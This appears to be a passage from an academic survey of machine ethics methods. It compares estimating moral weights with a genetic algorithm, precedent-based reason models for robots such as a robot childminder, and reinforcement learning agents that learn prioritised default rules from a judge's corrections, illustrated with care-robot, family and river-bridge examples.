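Alcaraz and colleagues estimated the default weights with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It generates possible solutions, scores them and uses the scores to decide where to look next. Each solution is a complete list of default weights between 0 and 5. Genetic algorithms are a type of metaheuristic, a general-purpose search method that usually finds a good solution but does not guarantee the best one.

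The program starts with ten identical lists in which every weight is 2.5. It scores a list by counting the training cases in which those weights give exactly the right set of permitted options. It keeps the best lists unchanged and replaces the others with new ones, each made by joining the first part of one parent list to the second part of another. It also sets one weight in each new list to a random value, which first makes the lists differ. It repeats the cycle up to 100 times and returns the highest-scoring list.

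### Results on invented cases

Alcaraz and colleagues tested the program on synthetic data, with no human verdicts. They generated a large random graph of considerations bearing on five options, gave each consideration a weight, and drew 500 random parts of the graph as cases. After calculating the verdict in each case, they hid the weights. They trained the program on 200 cases and tested it on the other 300. For every case, they gave the program the considerations that were present and the option or reason each one affected.

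In the first experiment, which used the additive formula, the program gave the right verdict in about 90 per cent of test cases when the graph had 50 considerations. With 100 considerations, accuracy was lower but still well above 80 per cent. Alcaraz and colleagues had expected a decline, because 200 training cases cover a smaller share of the possible combinations as the number of considerations grows.

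The second experiment varied both the formula that produced the verdicts and the one the program used to predict them. Average accuracy was between 90.3 and 95.7 per cent for every combination. It was lowest when the additive formula was used for both. The three other formulas scored about 93 per cent on the same verdicts, even though they were wrong for them. That gap is no larger than the typical variation between runs, but the results suggest that a program can predict verdicts well with the wrong formula for combining considerations.

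In the third experiment, each training verdict had a 10 to 40 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one. Accuracy stayed above 90 per cent even when the chance was 40 per cent. Alcaraz and colleagues concluded that the method suits real data, which is bound to contain mistakes. However, random errors are easier to handle than a bias shared by everyone who supplied the verdicts, because the program would learn the shared bias as a weight.

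The surprising result with noisy data led Alcaraz and colleagues to check how much the weights mattered by giving every consideration a weight of 2.5, which comes close to counting the reasons on each side. Accuracy was 62 per cent with the additive formula and 69 to 73 per cent with the others. They attributed roughly 30 to 40 percentage points of accuracy to good weights, but their figures support only 22 to 28. Even the lower estimate may be a poor guide to real dilemmas, because people tend to find a case hard when there is a serious reason on each side. Counting then gives a tie, so the verdict depends entirely on the weights.

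Alcaraz and colleagues had the true weights but did not report, for any experiment, how close their estimates came to them. The scoring also treated all errors alike, so a program that wrongly forbade one of two harmless options lost as much as one that permitted a serious wrong. Alcaraz and colleagues acknowledged that the framework was not ready for real-world use.

To use it, someone would also have to supply the graph, and they suggested that professional ethicists could do this. Alcaraz has since worked on automating the task, and *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) presents an algorithm that extracts arguments and the relations between them from decisions. The algorithm looks for reasons that make a norm inapplicable in some context, and for further reasons that reinstate the norm. This could save the ethicists much work, but a feature that predicts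 someone's decisions is not always one she would cite to justify them.

### Why verdicts leave the weights open

Suppose a care robot has to decide whether to wake a patient for a pill. The harm of missing the dose (a) is a reason to wake her. That she slept badly the night before (b) and that she asked not to be disturbed (d) are reasons to let her sleep. A moral judge, the person who tells the robot what it should do, has considered two cases. The robot should wake the patient if b is the only reason against it, and also if d is the only reason against it. Two sets of weights fit both verdicts:

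| Weights of a, b and d | a against b | a against d | a against b and d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 2 | Wake her (5 > 2) | Wake her (5 > 2) | Wake her (5 > 4) |
| 5, 3, 3 | Wake her (5 > 3) | Wake her (5 > 3) | Let her sleep (5 < 6) |

Both sets score perfectly on the training cases, so the genetic algorithm returns one of them by chance. That choice determines what the robot does when the patient has slept badly and has also asked not to be disturbed.

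Halving all three weights in the first row would not change any verdict, because only their relative sizes matter. But the two rows differ in whether a outweighs b and d together, and the judge's two verdicts give no evidence about that.

A verdict on the combined case would settle this question, but the number of combinations doubles with every reason added, and fifty reasons can combine in more than a million billion ways. Further verdicts may also leave some weights undetermined. If the judge says that the robot should wake the patient even when b and d both hold, weights of 5, 2, 2 and of 5, 1, 3 both fit all her verdicts. Suppose the reasons against waking the patient are now the patient's request and a sleeping room-mate, who has a weight of 2.5. The robot should wake the patient under the first set of weights, where these reasons total 4.5, but not under the second, where they total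 5.5.

If asked for her reasons, the judge might say that the pill outweighs either consideration alone but not both together, which fits only the second row of the table. Or she might say that the patient's health comes before any number of comforts. An ordering learned from stated reasons can record the priority of health directly, but it is harder for an ordering to record that two considerations count for more together than either does alone. The philosopher John Horty's model of reasons ranks them by priority, and Alcaraz and colleagues objected that it has no natural way to combine the strength of several reasons.

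### Whether weights add up

The two rows conflict on the combined case only if the weights of b and d add up. Alcaraz and colleagues chose the sum because it was the simplest rule they could think of, and said that others could replace it. They cited the philosophers Chris Tucker and Ralph Wedgwood in support of it and Geoff Keeling against it. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) had also used a sum, which it described as the most intuitive candidate but a controversial choice.

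Adding the weights of reasons fails most clearly when the reasons overlap. Suppose a patient is groaning and also tells the care robot that she is in pain. Each fact alone is a reason to call the nurse, with a weight of 3. Their sum is 6, but both are signs of the same pain, so the second adds little to the first. If the nurse is busy with a task that weighs 4, the sum would wrongly justify an interruption, because the two signs together should weigh only a little more than 3.

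The graph can represent the overlap because one fact may serve as both a reason and an attenuator. The groan can favour calling the nurse and also reduce the weight of what the patient says, perhaps to 0.5. The total is then 3.5, and the robot does not call the nurse. But the program only estimates weights for the arrows it receives, so somebody has to notice the overlap and draw the arrow. Alcaraz and colleagues criticised hand-coded systems because their designers must foresee how every contextual factor matters, but their own method leaves part of that work to whoever draws the graph.

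Knoks and Slavkovik later raised a related doubt about reinforcement learning. They argued that promises and harms are different kinds of reason, so one should expect reasons to be more than numbers that can always be added up. The graph partly addresses this objection because it keeps the promise and the hunger separate until the last step, but it then treats them as amounts of the same thing.

### Whether a reason keeps its weight

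Philosophers also disagree about whether a reason weighs the same in every case. Atomists hold that it does. Extreme holists hold that any reason's weight can vary with the context, and that a reason can favor an action in one case and count against it in another. Alcaraz and colleagues adopted a middle position from Tucker, in which every reason has a default weight and a modifier or undercutter explains each departure from it. For example, if a promise matters more because the man it was made to is dying, his condition is an amplifier.

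This position is plausible, but it makes the assumption of constant default weights hard to test, because a designer can add a modifier to account for any verdict that doesn't fit. Each modifier also adds a weight to estimate, which creates more ways to fit the same verdicts.

A reason's role can depend on the alternatives too. Yu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation*, discuss a case from Tucker in which a child is trapped in a burning building. A passer-by can rescue the child and suffer severe burns, keep a promise to meet a friend at a café, or stand and watch. Avoiding burns favours the café over the rescue but not over watching, since the passer-by avoids burns either way. Yu and colleagues therefore list as separate assumptions that an option brings the same reasons to every comparison and that each reason keeps its weight across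 comparisons.

The 2024 graph could avoid this variation by treating the burns as a reason against the rescue, but it would then be hard to reach Tucker's verdict that the rescue and the café are both permitted and watching is not. Suppose the child's life weighs 100 and the promise 25. The rescue scores 100 minus the weight of the burns, and the café scores 25, so the two tie only if the burns weigh exactly 75. If the burns weigh slightly less, the rescue is required, and if they weigh slightly more, it is forbidden.

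Tucker solves this by giving each reason two weights. Its justifying weight is its power to make an action permissible, and its requiring weight is its power to make the alternatives impermissible. An action is permissible if the justifying weight behind it at least equals the requiring weight behind each alternative. Avoiding burns has a justifying weight of 500 and a requiring weight of zero, so the passer-by may attempt the rescue but doesn't have to. In *From Metaethics to Machine Decisions*, Streit (2024) argues that a distinction like this resolves many paradoxes about actions that go beyond duty.

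In *Toward a Principle-Based Analysis of Dual-Scale Detachment*, De Wit, Knoks and van der Torre apply the two weights to a choice between saving one's partner and saving two strangers. Saving the partner seems permissible, even if all three lives are equally valuable. The model allows this if the reasons for saving the partner have enough justifying weight, without any increase in their requiring weight.

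De Wit and colleagues also found that a single scale satisfies a principle against dilemmas, while the dual scale does not. On a single scale, some option always has the highest score, so at least one is permitted. With two weights, two options can each have enough requiring weight to forbid the other, which would leave a robot with nothing it may do. The second weight also doubles the number of values a program must estimate from the same verdicts.

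## Learning from decided cases and the reasons given for them

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a court that decides a case also gives its reason, and later courts have to respect both. The philosophers Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty adapted this practice for machines in *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022). In their approach, a system records people's decisions, each with its stated reason, and works out what the record requires in a new case. A program that estimates weights from verdicts has to guess which facts mattered to the judge, but this system has the judge's stated reason.

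Canavotto gave a talk with the same title a year later, and the University of Maryland's announcement (2023) describes the approach as a hybrid of writing norms by hand and learning them from data. The first method requires too much foresight from designers, and the second makes it hard to tell what the system has learned. In the hybrid, people state the norms themselves, but only one case at a time, as cases come up. Canavotto also discussed a possible application, a robot childminder.

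### What a decided case records

Suppose a robot looks after a girl called Lena, who asks to watch a film. Five facts bear on the request. She has finished her homework (p1), there is no school tomorrow (p2) and a friend is visiting (p3). But she is tired (d1) and has already watched an hour of television (d2). The robot asks her father, who says yes because she has finished her homework.

Each of these facts is a factor, meaning a feature of a case that always favours the same side. A fact situation is the set of factors present when someone decides. In this model, a reason is a set of one or more factors that favour the same side, so the father could also have cited the homework and the friend's visit together. A decided case consists of a fact situation, the reason relied on and the outcome. The father's case has the fact situation {p1, p2, p3, d1, d2}, the reason {p1} and the outcome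 "yes".

Horty set out how such a case binds later ones in *Reasons and precedent* (2011). His reason model of precedent requires a later court to reach a decision consistent with the earlier court's assessment of the balance of reasons. Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, gives the exact definition. A case with situation X and reason R ranks a set V of factors on the winning side above a set U on the losing side if

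U ⊆ X and R ⊆ V

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The stated reason, and any larger set that includes it, therefore outranks every set of opposing factors that was present. The father ranked finished homework above tiredness, above the hour of television, and above the two together. He did not rank the friend's visit above anything.

A record is consistent if no two of its cases rank the same pair of sets in opposite ways. Suppose that on another day Lena has finished her homework but is tired, no other factor is present, and her mother says no because Lena is tired. Her decision ranks tiredness above finished homework, which contradicts the father's decision.

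Comparing every possible pair of sets would take too long, so Canavotto uses a quicker test from a draft of Horty's *The Logic of Precedent* (published in 2025). A record is inconsistent exactly when it contains two opposite decisions and the reason for each was also present in the other case. The parents' decisions meet this condition, since Lena was tired on the father's day and had finished her homework on the mother's.

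A judge may add a new decision if the record stays consistent. Consistency depends on the decision together with its reason, so a judge who cannot refuse for one reason may still be able to refuse for another. If no available reason for refusing would keep the record consistent, the judge must say yes.

### Twelve situations or three

The five factors can combine into 21 situations with at least one factor on each side. There are 2³ − 1 = 7 ways to choose one or more of the three factors in favour and 2² − 1 = 3 ways to choose one or more of the two against, so there are 7 × 3 = 21 combinations.

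The father's decision settles every situation that contains p1, the finished homework. A refusal in such a situation would have to rely on tiredness, television or both, and both were present in his case. It would therefore contradict the record. If p1 is absent, his reason does not apply and a refusal is consistent with the record. When p1 is present, the other two factors in favour can each be present or absent, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 combinations. Each can occur with any of the three combinations against, so the decision settles 4 × 3 = 12 situations.

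Now suppose the robot recorded only the father's verdict. Horty calls this the result model. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats it as the special case of the reason model in which the reason contains all the factors on the winning side. The father's reason becomes {p1, p2, p3}, which rules out a refusal only when all three are present again. That leaves one combination of factors in favour and three combinations of factors against, so the verdict settles 1 × 3 = 3 situations.

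| Factors in favour | Situations settled if the reason is recorded | Situations settled if only the verdict is recorded |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | 3 | 0 |
| p2 | 0 | 0 |
| p3 | 0 | 0 |
| p1, p2 | 3 | 0 |
| p1, p3 | 3 | 0 |
| p2, p3 | 0 | 0 |
| p1, p2, p3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 3 |

The verdict-only model has to be this cautious. If Lena asks again when no friend is visiting, her father can refuse without contradicting his verdict, because the visit may have persuaded him. His verdict binds him only when the case for the film is at least as strong as it was the first time.

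The advantage of recording reasons grows with the number of factors. If m factors favoured the winning side and the judge cited k of them, the stated reason settles 2^(m−k) times as many situations as the verdict alone. The father cited one of three factors, so his reason settles four times as many. If he had cited both the homework and the visit, it would settle twice as many, and if he had cited all three factors, there would be no gain. With ten factors in favour and one cited, the ratio is 512.

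These gains depend on people meaning what they say. Recording the reason "because she has finished her homework" has the same effect as recording a second verdict that Lena may watch the film even when finished homework is the only factor in her favour and both factors against her apply. Her father may never have considered that case. If he would have said no, his casual remark has committed the robot to a mistake. The robot could guard against this by describing the harder case to him and asking whether he would still say yes before it records his reason.

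### How the record grows and when to ask

Suppose the mother's first decision concerns an evening when there is no school tomorrow but Lena is tired and has not finished her homework. She says no, because Lena is tired. This is consistent with the father's decision, since his reason was absent that evening. Her decision settles the situation she faced and the same situation with an hour of television added. The two parents have now settled 14 of the 21 situations. The other seven are open, meaning either answer would be consistent with the record.

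The robot should ask a person about the open situations. For example, Lena may be tired when there is no school tomorrow and a friend is visiting. The mother ranked tiredness above a free morning, but no friend was visiting then. The person's answer adds another case to the record.

Many people can build a record in this way without meeting or agreeing on a policy. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty argued that courts are best thought of as generating "a social priority ordering on reasons" rather than making and modifying rules. Many courts build this ordering piecemeal, each responding to particular circumstances. Lena's parents can do the same without writing a rule about films. Each parent needs to decide only the case at hand, and the robot checks the decision against the earlier ones. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposes a related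 method for reinforcement learning agents, in which a judge's corrections build up a set of prioritised default rules.

The care robot from the previous section shows how this differs from estimating weights. The moral judge would wake a patient for her pill despite either a bad night or a request not to be disturbed, but the program settled by chance what to do when both facts held. Suppose the judge gave the harm of missing the dose as her reason both times. Letting the patient sleep because of both facts would contradict neither decision, because the two facts had never been present together. The case is therefore open, and the robot asks the judge. If the judge answers that it should let the patient sleep, that decision is also consistent with the earlier two, because the model ranks sets of factors, so two considerations together can outrank a third that outranks each of them alone.

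The Andersons' program for refused treatments gave an answer in all eighteen possible cases after training on four. The verdict-only model, extended to allow for degrees of harm and benefit, would settle sixteen of them from the same four verdicts. The antibiotic case settles all nine in which the refusal is fully autonomous, because if a health worker should accept such a refusal when the most harm and benefit are at stake, she should also accept it when less is at stake. The other three verdicts settle seven of the remaining nine. In the last two cases, the refusal is not fully autonomous and would allow some harm but forgo no benefit. The program's answer in both is that the worker should try again, but under the verdict-only model they would go to an ethicist. So only a small part of the program's principle is speculative in this dilemma, and the verdict-only model can identify that part.

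The reason model's ordering also contains only comparisons that some case supports directly, so they cannot be combined to derive new ones. Suppose that one case ranks finished homework above tiredness, another ranks tiredness above a free morning, and a third ranks a free morning above an hour of television. If each factor had a fixed weight, it would follow that finished homework outweighs the hour of television. This does not follow in the reason model. The robot may therefore ask a question whose answer seems obvious, but it does not have to assume that a factor keeps the same strength from one case to the next, an assumption that holists about reasons reject.

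One drawback is that the record depends on the order in which people decide. Suppose the mother had decided first, when Lena had finished her homework but was tired, and had said no because Lena was tired. The father could not then have allowed the film because of the homework alone, although he could have allowed it because of the homework and the friend's visit together. The robot would have learned different priorities from the same two parents with the same opinions. Courts can defend this by its benefits for social coordination, as Horty did in justifying the common law, because people can plan better if settled questions stay settled. That defence is weaker for a robot that is supposed to do what is right, and the parents would need some way to reopen a decision that both have come to regret.

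### Who supplies the factors

The model starts from a list of factors that someone has to write. If nobody lists fever, the record will require a yes whenever Lena has finished her homework, even when she has a fever, and nothing in the record will show that this is wrong.

Adding the missing factor later is fairly easy. Once fever is on the list, a parent can refuse the film because Lena has a fever. That refusal is consistent with the father's decision, provided she had no fever when he made it. The old decisions still apply in situations without the new factor. But someone has to check whether the new factor was present in the earlier cases, since a robot that did not look for fever has no record of it.

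Another difficulty is deciding whether a factor applies. If Lena yawns at five o'clock, her parents may disagree about whether she is tired. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021), in *Precedential Constraint*, treat the step from facts to factors as a separate stage, governed by what they call ascription precedents. Other precedents divide a case into issues or settle conflicts between opposing factors within an issue. If the father has ruled that one yawn before dinner does not make Lena tired, the robot can apply that ruling too. Precedents can then partly supply the factors as well, but someone still has to notice that the yawn might matter.

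Language models might take over some of this work, such as proposing factors from an ordinary description of what happened. Horty is one of three leaders of AXAIS, a project that combines language models with logic and legal reasoning to acquire and explain norms for AI systems. It is listed in the *Information and Communication Technology Call 2023* of the WWTF, a research funding programme in Vienna. The objections in its description to hand-written norms and to machine learning are much the same as those in Canavotto and Horty's work.

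The requirement that a factor always favours the same side is harder to relax. A friend's visit may be a reason to watch a film on most evenings, but a reason not to if the friend finds films frightening. The designers can split the factor into "a friend is visiting who likes films" and "a friend is visiting who dislikes them", but only after they have noticed that it can favour either side.

### Factors that depend on other factors

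Parents tend to justify a treat by saying that a child has behaved well, and seldom list particular facts unless someone asks why they think so. Canavotto and Horty, in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, extend the model to reasons like good behavior. A base-level factor is one whose application nobody disputes, such as that a child made the bed. An intermediate factor, such as that a child behaved at home, depends on other factors, and people can disagree about whether it applies.

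In their example, Jo and Jack are the parents of Emma and Max. Emma has folded her clothes and handed in her homework, but she threw her toys on the floor and was inattentive in class. She asks Jo for ice cream. From the folded clothes, Jo concludes that Emma tidied her room and therefore behaved at home. From the inattentiveness, Jo concludes that Emma misbehaved at school. Jo allows the ice cream because Emma behaved at home, in spite of the misbehaviour at school.

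Later Max, who has made his bed but interrupted his teacher, asks Jack for ice cream. His case shares no base-level facts with Emma's. If the record contains only base-level facts, Jo's decision ranks folding clothes above throwing toys and being inattentive, so Jack may refuse. If the record also includes the intermediate factors, Max, like Emma, behaved at home but misbehaved at school. Jo ranked behaving at home above misbehaving at school, so Jack must allow the ice cream. A reason stated at this level can settle cases that share no base-level facts with the original.

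Leaving out the intermediate steps can also create a constraint that nobody intended. Canavotto and Horty show this with a second abstract example, which can be illustrated with the same family. A girl has folded her clothes, handed in her homework and been inattentive in class. The parent finds that the girl behaved at school, because the homework matters more than the inattention, and then allows the ice cream because the girl behaved at home. The next day, a boy has folded his clothes and been inattentive, but has not handed in any homework. If the first decision is reduced to base-level facts, it ranks folding clothes above inattention, so the boy must have his ice cream. But the first parent never compared good behaviour at home with bad behaviour at school, because that parent found no bad behaviour at school. If the record includes the parent's full reasoning, the boy's case can be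 decided either way.

Trevor Bench-Capon, who had helped Horty develop the original model, objected that intermediate factors have no place in legal precedent. Legislation and leading cases state the top-level issues that a court must resolve. The intermediate factors in computer models of law, he argued, come from the engineers who built the models, and nothing suggests that judges use or would acknowledge them. Because these factors are not part of the law, a decision about them cannot bind a later court.

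Canavotto and Horty conceded that he might be right about the areas of law he had in mind, but replied that they were trying to understand normative reasoning in general, including in the ethics of AI. This seems a good answer for a robot childminder, since "she behaved at home" is the kind of thing parents say. It is weaker when engineers draw up the hierarchy themselves, because the robot would then hold parents to distinctions they had never made.

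The extension also helps with explanation. The University of Maryland's *Ilaria and Jeff at workshop in York* (2023) summarises a talk in which Canavotto said that most systems of this type support a new decision by citing a similar precedent, while hers shows how the facts of the new case support higher-level concepts. The robot could tell Max that he may have ice cream because he made his bed, which counts as behaving at home, and that this takes priority over his misbehaviour at school. Max would probably find that easier to follow than a comparison with his sister's case.

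Bench-Capon also criticised the hierarchies, arguing that different facts can establish the same intermediate factor with different strengths. Making a bed may show less good behaviour than folding a pile of clothes, and interrupting a teacher may be worse than daydreaming. If so, Jack has grounds for treating Max differently. Prakken and van Woerkom (2025), in *Defending the hierarchical result models of precedential constraint*, reply that some of his examples treat intermediate factors as dimensions, which are features that come in degrees. They argue that a version of the verdict-only model with dimensions avoids the criticism.

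The reason model has trouble, however, with features that come in degrees. Suppose a parent allows Lena a film because she has finished her homework, when bedtime is forty minutes away. The next evening is the same except that bedtime is thirty-five minutes away. A parent who wants to refuse can give as a reason that only thirty-five minutes are left. That reason did not apply the evening before, so the first decision did not rank finished homework above it, and the refusal is consistent with that decision. Any slight weakening of the case for the film gives a parent a new reason to refuse. Past decisions then constrain a new one only when the new case is at least as strong in every respect. The verdict-only model already requires that much, so stating a reason adds nothing. *Modifying the reason model* (Horty, 2020) proposes a change to the definition that keeps the two models distinct when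 features come in degrees. An engineer can also avoid the problem by turning each of these features into a yes-or-no factor, such as "bedtime is less than half an hour away", but someone then has to choose the cut-off.

### Records that contradict themselves

When many people decide cases over several years, some of their decisions will conflict. The original definition of a permitted decision requires the record to be consistent after the decision is added. No addition can make an inconsistent record consistent, so once there is a conflict, the definition, read literally, forbids every decision in every future case, including cases unrelated to the conflict.

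Horty suggested a remedy in 2011, and Canavotto worked out its consequences. Under the new definition, a decision is permitted if it adds no new inconsistency to those already in the record. When the record is consistent, this gives the same results as the old definition. Canavotto proved that even when the record is inconsistent, at least one decision is permitted in every situation, so the record may require either decision or leave the question open, but it never requires both.

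One of her examples concerns people who have moved abroad and want to change the country where they pay income tax. Mr A had a permanent job in the new country but had spent only one month there. The court decided for his home country because of the short stay. Mrs B's situation was the same, except that she had also opened a bank account in the new country. The court decided for her because of the job. The decisions conflict because the court ranked the job and the short stay in opposite orders.

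Mr C also has a permanent job abroad after only one month there, but he still owns a house in his home country and has no foreign bank account. Canavotto's definition requires a decision against him. The job is the only reason in his favour, and the court had already found in Mr A's case that a job was not enough after so short a stay. Mrs B's success does not help him. She had no house at home counting against her, so her case shows that a job outweighs a short stay, but not that it outweighs a short stay and a house together.

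The general test checks whether a proposed decision has defeaters or supporters. A defeater is an earlier case that went the other way even though the reason now proposed was present, and whose prevailing reason is present again now. Mr A's case is a defeater of a decision for Mr C. A supporter is an earlier case that went the same way, for a reason included in the one now proposed, even though all the opposing factors now present were also present then. The record forbids a decision exactly when that decision has a defeater and no supporter.

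The test is also quick to run. With twenty factors on each side, the definition requires comparing 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, pairs of opposing reasons. With a hundred earlier cases on each side, Canavotto's procedure needs at most 300 comparisons.

A single conflict between decisions may leave most of the record's guidance intact, as the example of Lena's parents shows. Suppose the record contains the father's original decision and a later one in which the mother refused because Lena was tired. In the mother's case, finished homework was the only factor in favour and tiredness the only one against. Before her refusal, the record forced a yes in all twelve situations with finished homework. Now two of them are open: the situation the mother decided, and the one that adds the hour of television. In the other ten, Lena either has something else in her favour or is not tired, so the mother's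 decision cannot support a refusal and the father's still forces a yes.

In some open situations, every possible decision has both a defeater and a supporter. Canavotto suggests treating a decision as better than its rival if it has fewer defeaters and at least as many supporters. She leaves unresolved what to do when some reasons for one side outweigh some of the reasons for the other but are outweighed by others.

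Counting decisions makes some sense in law, where a long line of similar decisions carries authority. In a household, it would give more influence to whichever parent is home more often. The robot would do better to show the parents both decisions and ask what distinguishes them, as the Andersons' GenEth does when an ethicist's verdicts conflict. The mother might say that Lena was ill that day, which would add a factor to the list and remove the conflict. If the parents find no difference, one of them has to withdraw a decision. A higher court can overrule a lower one, but a family or hospital ward using such a robot would have to decide in advance whose decisions prevail.

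## Agents that learn from being told what they did wrong and why

The robot childminder asks a parent whenever the record leaves a question open, but a delivery robot that comes across an accident may have only seconds to act and nobody to ask. Baum and colleagues, at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence in Saarbrücken, designed a reinforcement learning agent that acts first and learns from criticism afterwards. When it does something wrong, a moral judge tells it what it should have done and why. The agent adds this to its reason theory, a set of default rules with priorities among them, and follows the amended theory from then on.

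The running example is a delivery robot in a small simulated world. The robot has to take a parcel from the north shore of a river to the south shore as fast as possible, and the only way across is a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown after a while unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot drives onto a square of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person into the river.

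In the hard case, a woman is drowning on the far side, and a man on the bridge is blocking the way to her. The robot can wait until he has crossed, or it can drive on at once and push him into the water. Baum and colleagues asked for an action that the robot can justify, and did not try to settle which choice is morally right. The judge's corrections are meant to bring the reasons the robot has learned closer to the ones that actually apply.

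### How the robot works out which rules bind

The robot applies its theory with a logic that Horty published in 2012. The finished theory for the bridge has two default rules and one priority:

- Waiting rule: a person is on the bridge → wait
- Rescue rule: a person is drowning → rescue that person
- Waiting rule < rescue rule

The sign < means that the rule on the right has the higher priority. Each time it acts, the robot combines this theory with the facts of the moment, W, and looks for a set of rules, S, that it can accept together. Relative to any such set, a rule can have four kinds of status:

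| Status | Condition |
|---|---|
| Triggered | W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ the rule's "if" part |
| Conflicted | W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ the negation of what the rule requires |
| Defeated | Some triggered rule has higher priority, and W together with what that rule requires ⊢ the negation of what this rule requires |
| Binding | Triggered, not conflicted and not defeated |

Conc(S) stands for everything the accepted rules require, ∪ joins two sets, and ⊢ means "logically implies". Horty calls S a proper scenario if the rules that bind relative to S are exactly the rules in S, so someone who accepts those rules has no grounds for dropping any of them or adding another.

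In the hard case, W contains three facts: a man is on the bridge, a woman is drowning, and the robot cannot both wait and rescue her. The robot works out the third fact by comparing possible next steps. Waiting rules out only the step onto the bridge, but rescuing the woman requires that step, so no next step lets the robot do both. If she had fallen in beside the north shore, a step towards her would have let it do both, and both rules would have bound the robot.

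With two rules, there are four sets to test. The table lists the rules that bind relative to each set, before and after a robot learns the priority.

| Rules accepted | Binding without a priority | Binding if the rescue rule has priority |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both | Rescue rule |
| Waiting rule | Waiting rule | None |
| Rescue rule | Rescue rule | Rescue rule |
| Both | None | None |

A set is proper for a robot if its row has the same entry in the first column and in that robot's column. Without a priority, the robot can accept either rule alone, and it picks one at random. Once the rescue rule has priority, the set containing only the waiting rule is no longer proper. The woman's danger triggers the rescue rule even though the robot has not accepted it, and the rescue rule defeats the waiting rule. The only proper set left contains the rescue rule alone. A filter called a shield then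 blocks every next step that does not fit the accepted rules.

### From a correction to a rule and a priority

Suppose the robot has learned to wait for people on the bridge but has no rule about drowning. It waits, and the woman drowns. The judge tells it, "You should have rescued her, because she was drowning." The robot receives this as a pair: the action it should have taken (rescue) and the reason for it (a person is drowning).

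The robot first checks whether it already has a rule leading from that fact to that action. It has none, so it adds the rescue rule. It then ranks this rule above every rule in the set it had acted on, which included the waiting rule. The correction has therefore added both a rule and a priority. If the robot had known both rules and picked the waiting rule at random, the same correction would have added only the priority. If nobody had been on the bridge, the robot would have been acting on no rule, and the correction would have added only the rescue rule.

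From then on, the robot will rescue first whenever both facts hold and it cannot satisfy both rules. It will do this whether there is one man on the bridge or five, and whether the woman is a strong swimmer or has already gone under. Horty also described theories in which priorities depend on reasons, which could take such differences into account. Baum and colleagues used the simpler version, in which a priority is the same in every case.

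A judge who wants an exception can give a further reason, but must choose it from a fixed set of labels for morally relevant facts. Someone has to supply these labels in advance, like the childminder's factors. If the robot's only label is "a person is on the bridge", it can't learn from the reason "because there were five people on the bridge". Baum and colleagues also assumed that someone gives the robot a list, for every state, of the next steps that could begin a rescue or any other required action. The robot learns only how to connect facts and actions that its designers have already defined.

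The judge gives feedback only when the robot has done something wrong. If a robot without a priority happens to choose the rescue, it gets no feedback and will choose at random again the next time. After three such dilemmas, the robot still has a one in eight chance of having chosen correctly every time and learned nothing. It has to make the mistake to learn the priority, which is acceptable in a simulation but not on a real bridge.

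### When corrections contradict each other

Now suppose the robot has learned to rescue first and pushes the man into the river on its way to the woman. A second judge tells it, "You should have waited, because a man was on the bridge." The robot already has the waiting rule, so it only adds a priority that ranks the waiting rule above the rescue rule. The earlier priority stays in place, so each rule now outranks the other.

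Horty's logic requires priorities to form an order without circles, and the results are strange when they do not. In the hard case, each rule now defeats the other. If the robot accepts either rule, the other one defeats it. If it accepts both, they conflict. The only proper set is the empty one, so the robot has no obligations and the shield blocks nothing. It drives over the bridge with its parcel, pushes the man into the water and leaves the woman to drown, which neither judge wanted. (The definition can also be read so that only an accepted rule can be defeated. In that case no set is proper, and the program has nothing to choose from.)

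Further corrections cannot fix this. If a judge again says that the robot should have rescued the woman, the robot finds that it already has the rescue rule. It then tries to rank that rule above the rules it acted on, but it acted on none, so nothing changes. The procedure can add rules and priorities but cannot remove them.

The pseudocode that Baum and colleagues published in 2024 does not check whether a new priority contradicts an old one, although the precedent model that inspired their way of learning does. They recognised that people might give inconsistent feedback and left the problem to future research. For a first implementation, they planned to use a program as the judge so that the feedback would always be consistent. The reason theory also does not keep the cases behind its rules and priorities, so the robot cannot show two judges where their decisions conflict.

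A judge can cause a circular ranking even if she never contradicts herself, because the robot ranks the rule it should have followed above every rule it was acting on, including rules that had nothing to do with the mistake. Say the robot also has a rule to keep the road clear when an ambulance is coming. An ambulance is coming while the man is on the bridge and the woman is drowning. The robot waits beside the road, following both the waiting rule and the ambulance rule, and the judge says it should have rescued the woman. The robot now ranks the rescue rule above both of those rules, although it could have rescued her while keeping the road clear.

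Some weeks later, the robot can reach a drowning swimmer only along a road that an ambulance is using to take several badly injured people to hospital. The robot blocks the road, and the judge says it should have kept clear. The ambulance rule now also outranks the rescue rule, which makes the ranking circular even though the judge's two opinions are compatible. The robot could avoid this error by ranking a corrected rule only above the rules that conflicted with it at the time, and it already works out which rules conflict.

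### What happened in the simulation

Dargasz (2025) built the first working version in a master's thesis at Saarland University, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. She modeled the bridge world as a seven-by-seven grid and trained separate neural networks to deliver parcels, to rescue people and to predict which steps would push someone off the bridge. In her version of the learning procedure, the robot also infers that one rule outranks a third if the first outranks a second and the second outranks the third.

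This inference, which the precedent model does not allow, reduces the number of corrections needed, but it also makes circular rankings more harmful. Suppose three corrections rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. In the 2024 version, the robot could still resolve a conflict between only A and B. In Dargasz's version, it would infer that each rule outranks both of the others, so any conflict between two of them would leave it without obligations.

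No circle arose in Dargasz's experiments, because a program gave the corrections. She wrote the two rules and the priority for rescue into this program, which checked each of the robot's actions against them. After 100 episodes of feedback, each at most 100 steps long, the robot had learned both rules and the priority. This shows that the learning procedure works when the judge is consistent, never misses a mistake and cites only facts that the robot can detect.

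The robot recovered a theory that Dargasz had already written down and could have installed directly, so its success is not evidence that the procedure would work with people. Learning would be useful only if the corrections came from people who had not written their views down as rules. Baum and colleagues said this kind of criticism "comes naturally to humans", and it often does. But an onlooker at the river might just as naturally shout that the robot had stood there and done nothing, which contains no reason that the robot could learn.

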